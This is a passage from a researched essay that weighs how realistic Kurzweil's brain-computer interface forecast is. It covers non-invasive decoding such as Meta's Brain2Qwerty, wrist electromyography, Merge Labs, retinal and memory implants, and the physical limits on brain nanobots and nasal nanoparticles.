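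Magnetic fields pass through bone almost unchanged, so magnetoencephalography (MEG) avoids the blurring, but its signal still weakens with distance. The field of a small current falls with the square of the distance, so a sensor 40 millimetres away picks up a quarter of what it would at 20. The brain's field at the scalp is only around 100 femtoteslas, and the Earth's is about 500 million times stronger, so the scanner needs a magnetically shielded room. TechRadar's *Meta can turn your thoughts into words typed on a screen* reports that the slightest tilt of the head also scrambles the signal.

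Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can show activity in a cubic millimetre of brain, but blood flow lags by seconds, so each image mixes all the words from several seconds (*Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants*, 2024). At 150 words a minute, five seconds of speech contains about 12 words.

Researchers have worked around this by decoding the gist. Physics World describes a decoder from the University of Texas at Austin that reconstructs continuous language from fMRI, and Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* describes one that writes captions for what a person is seeing or picturing. Landymore's *New AI Can Figure Out What You're Thinking About* (2026) describes a system that redraws pictures from brain scans. Its makers trained it on scans of eight people looking at thousands of images. An AI image generator produces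 the final picture and can add plausible detail that the scan never contained, much as a language model does with words.

Ultrasound can image blood flow too, but bone absorbs and bends the sound. Lower frequencies get through far more easily but show less detail, because an image can't show much that is smaller than the wavelength. The wavelength in tissue is about 0.1 millimetres at 15 megahertz and about 3 millimetres at 0.5 megahertz. The sharpest ultrasound recordings of brain activity have come through an opening in the skull or a plastic patch that replaces part of it.

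### Typing inside a magnetic scanner

Meta has built the most accurate decoder of whole sentences that works from outside the head. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the first version, Brain2Qwerty, on 35 healthy volunteers. They read a short Spanish sentence, memorised it and typed it without seeing the result. Twenty people did this with EEG and twenty with MEG, so some did both.

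The software first uses a neural network to predict each key from the half-second of brain signal around the keystroke. A second network revises the predictions using the whole sentence, and a language model then corrects the spelling based on which letters tend to follow each other. For "las teorias reducen los numeros" ("theories reduce the numbers"), the first network produced "las tangpas re udnndl slindiis" and the second "las geoolas redicen los numeios". The language model corrected this to the exact sentence.

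On average the decoder got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. Error rates for individual MEG participants ranged from 19% to 45%. One wrong letter can spoil a word, so errors affect a larger share of words than of characters. If errors at 32% fell at random, only about 15% of five-letter words would come out intact (0.68⁵), though real errors cluster, which leaves more words readable. The volunteers, typing blind, got only 3.9% of keystrokes wrong.

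The decoder relies mainly on finger movements. When it guessed wrong, it tended to pick a key close to the right one. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tests whether the rhythm of typing was revealing the letters. With artificial signals that kept the timing but contained no brain activity, accuracy averaged over all characters fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, not far above the 3.45% expected from guessing, so the letters do come from the brain signal.

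The first version needed the exact time of every keystroke, which only the keyboard could supply. Its successor, Brain2Qwerty v2, removes that requirement. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine volunteers for ten hours each while they typed about 22,000 sentences in total. The decoder got 39% of words wrong on average and 22% for the best participant. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives the average error rates with different language software:

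| Software | Characters wrong | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brain decoder alone | 28% | 55% |
| With letter statistics, as in the first version | 26% | 43% |
| With a fine-tuned large language model | 31% | 39% |

The large language model improved word accuracy but made more letter errors. When the signal is weak, it generates a fluent but incorrect sentence, as the model in Harrell's system sometimes does. One volunteer typed "cars are not allowed on this road", and the screen showed "had she not fallen down the stairs".

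Meta's publicity is slightly more favorable than the results. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) says that more than half of the best participant's sentences had at most one wrong word, while The Decoder puts the figure at 47%. Meta also says the system can decode in real time, but The Decoder says it can't yet.

Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling adds roughly the same gain. They have not yet seen a ceiling, which is encouraging, but the amount of data needed grows quickly. If each doubling cut the word error rate by five percentage points, getting from 39% to 4% would take seven doublings, or 1,280 hours in the scanner if all the data had to come from one person. Harrell's implant was usable with a small vocabulary after half an hour.

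The people who most need such a device can't type. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), a paper on a contest for decoding speech from MEG, says there is "currently no clear path" from decoding typing to patients who cannot move their fingers. Decoding speech from outside the skull is much harder. On a public set of MEG recordings made while a volunteer listened to audiobooks, the best result in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* puts the right word among the top ten guesses 63% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, because there were only 50 words to choose from.

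A healthy person could simply use a keyboard. Jean-Rémi King, who leads Meta's brain research, said in 2025, "I don't think there is a path for products because it's too difficult," according to Gadget Review's *Meta’s New AI System Translates Brain Activity to Text with 80% Accuracy*.

### Reading the wrist instead

Meta had already given up on its own consumer brain interface. *Meta Shows Off Its Promised Mind-Reading Wristband, After Canceling Its Brain-Computer Interface* explains that the company turned to wristbands because it thought they could reach the market sooner.

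To move a finger, the brain sends commands down the spinal cord to motor neurons. Each spike from a motor neuron fires all the muscle fibres it controls, often hundreds at once, so the muscle amplifies the neuron's signal. Because the muscle lies just under the skin, with no bone in the way, electrodes inside a wristband can pick up its signals. This method is called surface electromyography.

Meta's researchers published results for their prototype in *Nature* in 2025. A typical user could hit 0.66 targets a second in a navigation task, make 0.88 recognisable gestures a second, and write 20.9 words a minute by tracing letters by hand. heise online's *Meta turns the wrist into a computer interface* reports that the company trained the software on more than 6,500 people so that it works on someone new without calibration. By contrast, Brain2Qwerty v2 needed ten hours with each volunteer.

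At one bit per character, 20.9 words a minute is about 1.7 bits per second, a third of the speed of a competent typist, so a keyboard is still better at a desk. The wristband is more useful to someone who is walking, carrying shopping or wearing smart glasses and wants to answer a message without taking out a phone or speaking aloud. Meta has sold a version with its Ray-Ban Display glasses since September 2025.

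In a healthy person, the hand commands that Neuralink's N1 reads also reach the wrist, after the brain and spinal cord have combined signals from many neurons into a few strong ones. A consumer who wants to control a computer by barely moving a finger can therefore get most of what the N1 offers from a removable wristband. The band can't read silent thoughts, but the N1 doesn't either. The band's main disadvantage compared with the N1 is that it is little use to paralysed people like Arbaugh.

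Decoders could also get words from the muscles of the face. *Myovox* (2026) describes one that used 31 electrodes on one healthy speaker, with no scanner. It got about 41% of words wrong, close to the figure for Brain2Qwerty v2. But the speaker was talking aloud, so a microphone would have done far better.

### Merge Labs

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is backing a more ambitious approach through Merge Labs, a company he co-founded that announced its plans in January 2026. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the other founders are Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig on the business side and the scientists Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman.

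Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first round from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Gülen (2026), in *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*, put the company's value at $850 million. OpenAI, which Altman already ran, was the largest investor in his new company, so the size of the round is weaker evidence of outside confidence than it looks.

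Merge Labs wants to use ultrasound to reach neurons without putting electrodes into the brain. It hopes to get higher bandwidth by combining biology, devices and AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. The same article reports that OpenAI says it invested because brain interfaces could give people a more natural way to interact with AI, and that OpenAI plans to help with scientific AI models.

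Ultrasound alone detects blood flow, with the same delay of seconds that limits fMRI. Shapiro's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology has engineered proteins that make cells visible on ultrasound, and a sensor of that kind might detect a neuron's activity more directly. To use it in people, doctors would have to deliver the protein's genes to the brain, much as other researchers propose to do with nanoparticles. This could avoid opening the skull, but a healthy person might hesitate over gene delivery almost as much as over surgery.

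Merge launched with money, well-regarded scientists and a research plan, but no working device. Vogels cited the company's fundraising in November.

### What would count as daily life by 2030

Much of Vogels's other evidence is also about money. He notes that Chinese brain-interface companies have raised more than 4.6 billion yuan in 33 rounds. Inside BCI found that this figure covers the first five months of 2026 and includes companies making implants. The largest round named in the source, about 2 billion yuan, went to BrainCo, whose products include bionic hands. Vogels also mentions a £69 million British research programme that funds 19 teams for four years. It began around January 2025, so the grants will run almost to the end of his forecast period, leaving little time to turn the results into a product.

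Whether Kurzweil's forecast comes true depends on what counts as a brain interface, just as his score depended on what counted as "common". In 2009 toy shops were already selling games in which players moved a ball with an EEG headset. If headbands that track sleep or concentration count, the forecast is very likely to come true. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026) reports that 39% of 500 American consumers surveyed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were interested in brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood. Only 29% would use a device controlled by thought. That is still more than the 20% who told Pew they wanted a chip, though the questions differ and people who say yes in a survey may not go on to use a device.

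The forecast is much harder to meet if the device has to read words or commands from the brain of someone going about their day. Within about four years, Meta's decoder would have to work outside a shielded room and in real time, train on far less data and make several times fewer mistakes. Smaller sensors may help it work outside the room. programjames (2026), in *Most Frontier Employee Work in 2028 Will Be Done Through Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that magnetic sensors working at room temperature are already on sale with about two-thirds the sensitivity of the superconducting kind. The Decoder reports that Brain2Qwerty v2 performed almost as well with half its sensors. A wearable helmet therefore looks feasible, but it would have to cope with the Earth's magnetic field and interference from passing cars and lifts. A wristband is much more likely to be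 in daily use by 2030, but it reads signals from muscles rather than the brain.

Vogels says he is most excited about devices that will "amplify our creativity, judgment, and memory". For example, an interface might help someone recover a memory. It would have to find the memory in the brain and bring it back into the person's awareness, and none of the research he cites has done either.

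## Putting information into the brain

Restoring a lost memory to someone's awareness would require writing to the brain as well as reading from it. So would Kurzweil's extra neocortex, which would have to send its results back. Doctors have stimulated nerves and brains for decades, so there is good evidence on how much information a device can write. Most of that evidence concerns the senses, and a little concerns memory.

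### How a pulse fires neurons

A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. An electrode can raise the voltage past that threshold by sending a short pulse of current through the surrounding tissue. The stimulator usually sends a second pulse in the opposite direction immediately afterwards, because charge that builds up can damage the tissue.

The current spreads in all directions and weakens as it goes. As a rule of thumb, the current needed to fire a cell rises with the square of its distance from the electrode:

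I = k × r²

Here I is the current in microamps, r is the distance in millimetres, and k is a constant that depends on the cell and the length of the pulse. Measurements of k vary widely, but about 1,300 is typical in the cortex. At that value, a pulse of 10 microamps fires cells up to 0.09 millimetres away, and a pulse of 100 microamps up to 0.28 millimetres. A cubic millimetre of cortex holds roughly 30,000 neurons, so the weaker pulse would reach about 85 neurons and the stronger one about 2,700.

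Engineers can't choose which cells within an electrode's range to stimulate. The current makes neurons that excite their neighbours fire at the same instant as neurons that inhibit them, which rarely happens in normal activity. It also activates axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals, and an axon passing the electrode may belong to a cell some distance away. Weaker pulses reach fewer cells, but if a pulse is too weak, the person notices nothing.

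### Why a flash of light is easier than a thought

Firing neurons in clumps is less of a problem where neighbouring neurons do similar jobs. The visual cortex forms a map of the visual field, so firing a few hundred neighbours there produces a phosphene, a spot of light in a particular place. The touch area of the cortex forms a map of the body, and the fibres of the auditory nerve are arranged by pitch. These layouts are much the same in everyone, so a surgeon knows roughly where to put the electrodes. The user can then point to where each spot of light appeared, and engineers can correct any errors.

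Nobody has found a comparable map of ideas. The neurons involved in remembering a friend or following an argument are mixed with others that have different functions, and their arrangement depends on the person's past. To tell someone through an implant that a bridge is closed, an engineer would have to activate the right neurons in the right order without activating the neurons around them.

Pulses also act on the connections a brain already has, and an expert's knowledge lies largely in connections between neurons that formed over years of study. In the mid-1980s the science writer David Ritchie predicted implanted "biochips" with which you could "instantly make yourself an expert" in Spanish literature or particle physics, according to a 2011 review in The New York Review of Books. Such a device would have to change vast numbers of those connections in the right way. Kurzweil's plan is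 less demanding because the knowledge would stay in the cloud, but each answer would still have to arrive as a pattern that the person's neocortex could interpret.

### Hearing with a few electrodes

The cochlear implant is the most successful device for writing to the nervous system. Most models have 12 to 22 electrodes to stimulate an auditory nerve of about 30,000 fibres. Each electrode covers a band of pitch, but their currents overlap, so users hear fewer distinct pitches than there are electrodes. To many adults, voices sound robotic or like beeps at first. After months of practice, most can follow speech in a quiet room, though music and noisy restaurants remain difficult.

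The implant restores a lost sense. It also gives its users new information, since they hear sentences for the first time, but that information arrives as sound. Their brains turn it into words and ideas, as they would with a healthy ear.

### Reading with a chip in the eye

Landymore (2026), in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*, reports that Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, calls his company's PRIMA implant "a cochlear implant for vision". It treats an advanced form of macular degeneration, which kills the light-sensing cells at the centre of the retina but leaves many of the nerve cells behind them alive. Surgeons slide a chip two millimetres wide under the damaged patch, and the patient wears glasses that film the scene and project it onto the chip in near-infrared light. Each of the chip's 378 pixels turns the light into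 pulses of current that make the surviving cells fire.

A ring-like return electrode around each pixel collects the current, which helps keep it from spreading. An earlier retinal implant, Argus II, stimulated the axons of distant cells as well as nearby cells, so its users saw a distorted picture.

Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, tested PRIMA in 38 people with an average age of 79. Of the 32 they could examine after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart. The average gain was 25.5 letters. Each letter counts as 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, so the smallest print the average participant could read shrank by a factor of about 3.2 (10^(25.5 × 0.02)). At home, 27 of the 32 could read letters, numbers or words.

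Much of this gain comes from magnification, since the participants could zoom in by up to 12 times. Without zoom, their average acuity through the chip was 20/417, meaning that they had to be 20 feet from a letter that a healthy eye can read at 417 feet. Pixel size sets this limit, which is about as good as their existing vision at the edges of their retinas. But ordinary magnifiers and implanted telescopes typically add only about 12 letters, so the chip seems to do more than magnify.

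The trial had no separate comparison group, and Science Corporation analysed the data. Nineteen people had 26 serious complications, most of which cleared up within two months. A questionnaire on how poor sight affected daily life showed no change, although the trial was too small to test this properly.

The chip is about 19 pixels across, and a legible letter needs around five pixels plus a gap, so only about three letters fit at once. Hodak compares the effect to looking through a straw. *Computer Chips in Our Bodies Could Be the Future of Medicine* (Kluger, 2025) reports that Alice Charton, an 87-year-old retired schoolteacher who took part in the trial, reads for an hour each morning and afternoon but still can't see faces. Another patient in France has finished a 300-page novel. The story was new to that patient, so the chip did convey new information, but it did so by supplying the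 shapes of letters, which the patient still had to read.

Science Corp. put PRIMA on sale in Europe in July 2026. A device like this restores sight but would not help a healthy person, whose eyes are far sharper than the vision it provides.

### Light and touch in the cortex

People who have lost their eyes or optic nerves need a device that bypasses both. On 29 October 2026 Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced that surgeons had put 544 electrodes into the visual cortex of a third blind volunteer. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that the developers compare the result to looking through the holes of a colander. Users can't read, recognise faces or do without a cane, but the implant is meant to help them with simple tasks guided by sight.

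This implant has more contacts than PRIMA has pixels but gives much poorer vision. One likely reason is that PRIMA's signal enters near the start of the visual system, so the retina and the relay stations behind it still process the picture. A device in the cortex skips those stages, so engineers have to imitate them.

Neuralink plans to do the same with Blindsight, an implant that would turn a camera's pictures into phosphenes. Musk said in June 2025 that the first one would come within six to twelve months, but AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* found no published report of a human implant by October 2026. On 3 December he called the first operation imminent, according to zhangguanghua's *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (2026). The FDA gave Blindsight its Breakthrough Device Designation in 2024, which speeds up the agency's review but doesn't mean that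 the device works.

Musk also says Blindsight will give sight to people born blind. That is a much bolder claim than saying it will restore lost sight. In these people, the visual cortex often takes on other work, such as touch and language, so the pulses may not look like anything to them.

Stimulating the cortex has worked better for touch. Electrodes in the touch area make people with spinal cord injuries feel pressure or tingling that seems to come from their own numb hand. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh connected such electrodes to sensors on a robotic hand, and their volunteer handled objects faster than he did by sight alone. The stimulation restored part of a lost sense and let him know when the robot's fingers had touched the object.

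### Boosting memory

Memory implants come closer to what Kurzweil has in mind. Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California spent decades working on one for the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that helps form new memories. Hampson, Song, Berger and colleagues reported the first successful test in people in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018). The test involved eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had already implanted electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures.

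The patients saw a picture, waited a moment, and then picked it out of four or five. The researchers recorded activity in CA3, a part of the hippocampus, and in CA1, which receives signals from CA3. From the trials in which a patient chose correctly, they built a model that predicted CA1's firing from CA3's. They then ran the model while the patient looked at new pictures and stimulated CA1 with pulses in the predicted pattern. Performance rose by 37%. In a second test, patients had to recognise pictures they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and performance rose by 35%. These are relative gains, so a 37% rise would take someone from 50 correct answers in 100 to about 68.

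Random pulses did not help, which suggests that the pattern mattered. But the model did not use any information about what was in the picture. Stimulation based on the model strengthened the patient's own recording of what they were looking at, and Hampson described it as a "boost", according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018).

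The same group then tried to write specific content. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) showed 14 epilepsy patients pictures from five categories: animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. They worked out a fixed pattern of pulses for each category in each patient, delivered a pattern for four seconds as a picture appeared, and tested recognition at least 15 minutes later. The pattern was sometimes the one for the picture's category and sometimes one for another category. There were enough trials to judge 67 combinations of patient and category.

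| Pattern played | Memory better | Memory worse | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the picture | 9 | 5 | 53 |
| Belonged to another category | 7 | 9 | 51 |

At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four significant results in each row, so the pulses probably had some effect. But a pattern that encoded the idea of a tool should have helped with tools far more than a pattern for buildings did, and the difference is slight. With only six or seven matching trials per combination, the experiment had about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect in any one of them. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns were less specific than they intended, and leave open whether they created a memory or strengthened an existing one. Even if the patterns had worked perfectly, picking one category out of five would have conveyed only log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, in four seconds.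 That is 0.6 bits per second, about a twentieth of the rate of speech.

A different method times stimulation to the brain's own activity. Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, analysed data from 50 epilepsy patients who were learning lists of words. Software detected activity that usually comes before forgetting and stimulated the left temporal cortex, on the side of the brain. Recall improved by 12.4%, while stimulation at random moments made no reliable difference. The pulses seem to have put the brain into a better state for learning, but they carried no information about the words.

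Nia Therapeutics is developing an implant of this kind for people with memory loss after a brain injury. The company says the device reads 60 channels in four brain regions. The device received its own Breakthrough designation in March 2026. Law (2026) reported in *Nia Therapeutics plans FIH memory loss implant trial after FDA green light* that the company was still preparing for its first human trial at the time.

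The nearest anyone has come to moving a memory between brains is an experiment with rats. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013) recorded the firing patterns of trained rats and played them into the hippocampus of rats that had never had to remember anything over a delay. The second group then did better when the researchers introduced delays, because the pulses helped them retain information they had picked up themselves.

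### Has an implant made a healthy person think better?

No published trial has shown an implant improving a healthy person's thinking. Surgeons have tested memory implants on epilepsy patients because those patients need electrodes anyway. Researchers have passed weak currents through the scalps of many healthy volunteers, but the gains have been small and inconsistent, and the currents are too diffuse to carry a message.

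The best clue to how healthy people would respond comes from patients with good memories. In the word-list study, patients with poor recall improved by 21.5%, and those with better recall by only 2.8%, which could easily be chance. In Roeder's trial, four patients with intact memories received stimulation on both sides of the brain, and none improved in any category. One explanation is that the pulses correct lapses, and someone with a good memory has fewer to correct. If so, better electrodes of the same kind would help patients with poor memories more but do little for anyone else.

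Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, disagrees. He told Kluger that restoring abilities and augmenting them depend on the same technology, and that as devices improve, "healthy people will want those abilities and be willing to undergo surgery". Florian Solzbacher of Blackrock gave Kluger the example of a soldier or firefighter who operates equipment without the delay of pressing a button. That would be augmentation, but it only requires a device that reads brain signals.

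### Can the brain learn a crude signal?

A supporter of Kurzweil could reply that engineers don't need to imitate natural activity, because the brain will learn what a new signal means. Cochlear implants are good evidence for this. The auditory nerve didn't evolve to receive pulses from 22 electrodes, yet people learn to hold conversations with the implants. The PRIMA results also support the reply. After six months, 20 of 35 participants had gained at least ten letters, and after a year 26 of 32 had. The chip was the same, so they probably improved through practice, including practice with the zoom.

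Cochlear implants work by feeding sound into a pathway that already handles sound. Their pulses also match other evidence, such as the movement of the speaker's lips, so users can keep checking their guesses about what was said. Results also depend heavily on age. Deaf children who receive an implant early often learn to speak and understand speech well, whereas adults who have been deaf from birth seldom learn to follow speech by hearing alone. A link to the cloud would give adults a kind of input that nobody has ever had, in parts of the neocortex that have no established way to receive it.

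Adults can learn new codes, as people do when they learn Braille or Morse. Someone with electrodes in the brain's touch area could probably learn to read letters from a pattern of taps. But this would be another way of reading, and it would have to be faster than reading with the eyes to be worth having.

Hodak's company is working on a more radical solution, a chip seeded with neurons grown from stem cells. The neurons would extend into the brain and form natural connections. The company put the first chip into a monkey in 2025. Hodak imagines 100,000 electrodes giving a billion synapses, or 10,000 per electrode. Living connections could end the problem of stray current, but all the synapses driven by one electrode would get the same signal, so the chip would have only 100,000 independent channels. It would still need a code for ideas, or a brain able to learn one.

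Michael Chorost, a writer who got a cochlear implant after going deaf in 2001, proposed a way for brains to communicate using very little code. In an example from his 2011 book *World Wide Mind*, a woman's implant detects that she is looking at a cat and sends the letters C, A and T to a friend's implant, which activates the friend's own memory of a cat. The friend learns that the woman has seen a cat, but not its breed, its colour or what it was doing. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that a phone call or a text message could have told the friend the same thing.

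## Nanorobots in the blood and nanoparticles through the nose

Even the best implants reach only small patches of the brain, and most require surgery. Kurzweil instead proposes nanorobots, or nanobots, which would travel through the capillaries to every part of the brain. In 2003 he called nanobots "a significant improvement over the idea of surgically installed neural implants". The quotation comes from a press release by Subsense (2026), a start-up he now advises.

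*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest technical account of how this might work. Co-author Robert Freitas has been publishing designs for medical nanorobots since the 1990s, and co-author Amara Angelica worked at Kurzweil Technologies. Martins and colleagues think such a link might be possible 20 to 30 years after the paper's publication, between 2039 and 2049. Kurzweil expects it in the 2030s, so even people who share his vision mostly expect it later.

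### A robot for every synapse

Martins and colleagues want to monitor every neuron and every synapse. An endoneurobot would sit inside each neuron at the start of the axon, where most spikes begin. A gliabot would sit inside each glial cell, a type of cell that supports neurons, and help pass data along. Much smaller synaptobots would sit next to the synapses.

| Robot | Number | Volume of each (cubic micrometres) | Total volume (cubic centimetres) |
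|---|---|---|---|
| Endoneurobot | 86 billion | 10 | 0.9 |
| Gliabot | 85 billion | 10 | 0.8 |
| Synaptobot | 24 to 242 trillion | 0.5 | 12 to 120 |

Doctors would inject the robots into the bloodstream. A trillion carrier robots, each holding 24 synaptobots, would make about ten round trips to deliver them all. The synaptobots would then send out 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, Martins and colleagues' estimate of everything the brain's synapses process. The data would travel along optical fibres inside the brain to transmitters in or near the skull. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries about 160 trillion bits per second, so one person would need the capacity of about 345 such cables. Looking up a fact would use only a tiny fraction of that capacity.

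The robots would also take up a lot of room. Martins and colleagues use a safe limit of 1% to 10% of an organ's volume and calculate that the synaptobots would fill at most 9% of the brain. Adding the other robots and the fibres, which would fill another 30 cubic centimetres, brings the total to about 152 cubic centimetres, or 11% of the brain. If each synaptobot could monitor ten synapses, the total would fall to about 3%.

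Nobody has built any of the three robots, or the "nanofactory" that would make them from diamond-like material. According to the captions, the paper's pictures do not show actual designs. Some possible components exist. Researchers have recorded spikes from inside a cell with a transistor on the tip of a silicon wire. They have also injected a fine electronic mesh through a needle a tenth of a millimetre wide, and have used similar meshes to track individual neurons for eight months or more.

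Kurzweil has described brain nanobots made from strands of DNA. Miles's article *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* (about 2015) mentions DNA robots that released drugs inside living cockroaches. Those robots could follow simple instructions, but they had no electronics for exchanging signals with a computer.

### Heat and power

In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013), Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues worked out the physical limits on recording every neuron in a mouse's brain. Co-author DJ Seo later helped found Neuralink, and another co-author, Mikhail Shapiro, helped found Merge Labs.

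Any device in the brain turns the power it uses into heat, which the blood has to carry away. Marblestone and colleagues assumed that brain tissue can stand a rise of about 2°C. Their figures for blood flow give a simple formula for the power that causes a given rise:

P = 0.038 × m × ΔT

P is the power in watts, m the mass of the brain in grams and ΔT the temperature rise in degrees. For a mouse's half-gram brain, the limit is about 40 milliwatts. For a human brain of 1,400 grams, it is about 106 watts if the heat spreads evenly. The brain itself produces about 16 watts, which leaves about 90 for the robots.

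Whether the robots would stay within 90 watts depends on how much energy they use per bit. The table applies Marblestone and colleagues' energy figures to the data rate that Martins and colleagues propose.

| Electronics | Joules per bit | Watts at 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Physical minimum for erasing a bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.0002 |
| Ambitious future chips | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.009 |
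| One switch in a 2013 chip | 10⁻¹⁵ | 55 |
| Complete wireless tag, 2013 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.3 million |

Physics does not rule the nanorobots out, but the engineering is a long way off. The wireless tag is the only complete working device in the table, and it would exceed the limit by a factor of about 48,000. Closing that gap takes 15 to 16 doublings in efficiency. Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every 16 months, counted from 2013, would close it in about 2034, in line with his forecast, but that rate describes the price of computing. Marblestone and colleagues reported that energy savings had slowed because transistors had been stuck at about one volt since around 2005. They expected lower voltages in ordinary chips to cut energy use tenfold at most.

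Kurzweil could manage with far fewer robots. Suppose he needed only one recording channel for each of his 300 million neocortical modules. Marblestone and colleagues describe a small wireless implant that used 2.5 microwatts per channel, so 300 million channels would use 750 watts. The neocortex alone could shed only about 30 watts of added heat. They also calculated that a simple amplifier could pick out spikes with as little as 0.06 microwatts, which would bring the total down to 18 watts. That would leave about 12 watts for processing the data and sending it out, so this smaller system looks possible in principle, but in 2013 real amplifiers drew six to ten times that minimum.

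The robots would also need power. A chip the size of a cell catches very little radio energy, and the light needed to run a wireless tag that small would be dangerously bright. The chip could perhaps run on the glucose in the blood, as cells do, but that would take fuel cells at least ten thousand times as powerful as those available in 2013. Nurmikko (2026), in *Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation*, reviews brain chips the size of a grain of sand and says even these need an efficient way to receive energy through the skin and skull. A grain half a millimetre wide has 250 million times the volume of a synaptobot.

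### Getting the signal out

Radio is a poor way to get that much data out of the brain. Transmitters can work independently only if they are about a wavelength apart, which is three centimetres at 10 gigahertz, so a human brain would have room for about 50. Higher frequencies have shorter wavelengths and can carry more data, but the water in the brain absorbs them.

Marblestone and colleagues thought that infrared light or ultrasound might work instead. At 10 megahertz, ultrasound has a wavelength of only 0.15 millimetres, so a great many transmitters could operate side by side. It loses about two-thirds of its power in each centimetre of brain, which engineers could cope with. But it loses 220 decibels per centimetre in bone, so almost none would get through the skull. A surgeon would have to put the receiver inside the skull, unless the robots could build it there themselves.

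### Past the body's defences

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought Kurzweil's date was too early. He told Miles that nanobots would need a power source and would have to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies. They would also have to avoid damaging the proteins and sugars in the tiny spaces between brain cells.

Martins and colleagues do not expect well-designed robots to provoke the brain's immune cells, but nobody can test this without a robot. The robots would also have to cross the blood-brain barrier, a layer of tightly joined cells lining the brain's capillaries that keeps out about 98% of small-molecule drugs and most larger objects. An endoneurobot would be about 2.2 micrometres across, too wide for the half-micrometre gaps that researchers have reported in the barrier. The robots might instead copy white blood cells, which squeeze between the barrier's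 cells and let it close behind them. Doctors can also open the barrier briefly with ultrasound or a drug, but that would let other things in too.

Kurzweil has said that nanobots would leave the brain on command, but a broken one could not respond. If 1% of 242 trillion synaptobots failed each year, other robots would have to find and remove about 77,000 every second.

James Friend, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, was more hopeful than Linden. He told Miles that brain nanobots could be working within two to five years, for example to prevent epileptic seizures. He was less sure about FDA approval, which he thought could take "anywhere from only a few years to never happening" because people would worry about leaving mysterious things in their heads. More than ten years later, doctors still have no such treatment.

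### Particles through the nose

Subsense, which Kurzweil joined in September 2026 as a product and vision adviser, is working on nanoparticles that would be much simpler than robots, with no motor, battery or computer of their own. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that a user would inhale the charged particles, much like an allergy spray, and put on a cap containing magnetic coils. The cap would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity.

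The company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. At the event announcing Kurzweil's role, it showed a non-working model of the cap. Oreskovic thinks the technology is years from being available, if it ever leaves the laboratory. Chowdhry (2026), in *Subsense*, reports that the company will start with medical uses such as Parkinson's disease and hopes to make a consumer device later.

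When Subsense announced its latest $10 million in funding, it said its particles had stimulated cells and picked up signals in laboratory dishes. The money came from Golden Falcon Capital, which, according to Medical Device Network, belongs to Subsense's co-founder Artem Sokolov and also led the company's first round. As with Merge Labs, the sum is therefore weaker evidence of outside confidence than it seems.

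The closest published research uses magnetoelectric particles. Part of each particle changes shape in a magnetic field and squeezes another part, which produces a voltage. Since magnetic fields pass easily through bone, a coil outside the head can make the particles create small electric fields deep inside the brain. Martins and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which researchers did this in mice.

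Getting enough particles to the right place is difficult. At least 90% of those injected into a vein end up in other organs before they reach the brain. Subsense's nasal route may avoid some of this loss, because the nerves for smell run from the nose into the brain, but usually only a small part of a dose takes that path. Some nanoparticles also damage the brain's dopamine system. There is no evidence that Subsense's particles do this, but such damage would be especially serious for Parkinson's patients, who have already lost many of their dopamine-producing cells.

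The cap would also have to control and read the particles separately. A coil's field covers a wide area, so all the particles in it would respond together unless engineers found a way to tell them apart. Reading them would be harder still, because the cap would have to detect the faint response of particles next to one neuron at a distance of 15 to 20 millimetres.

### Electronics carried by immune cells

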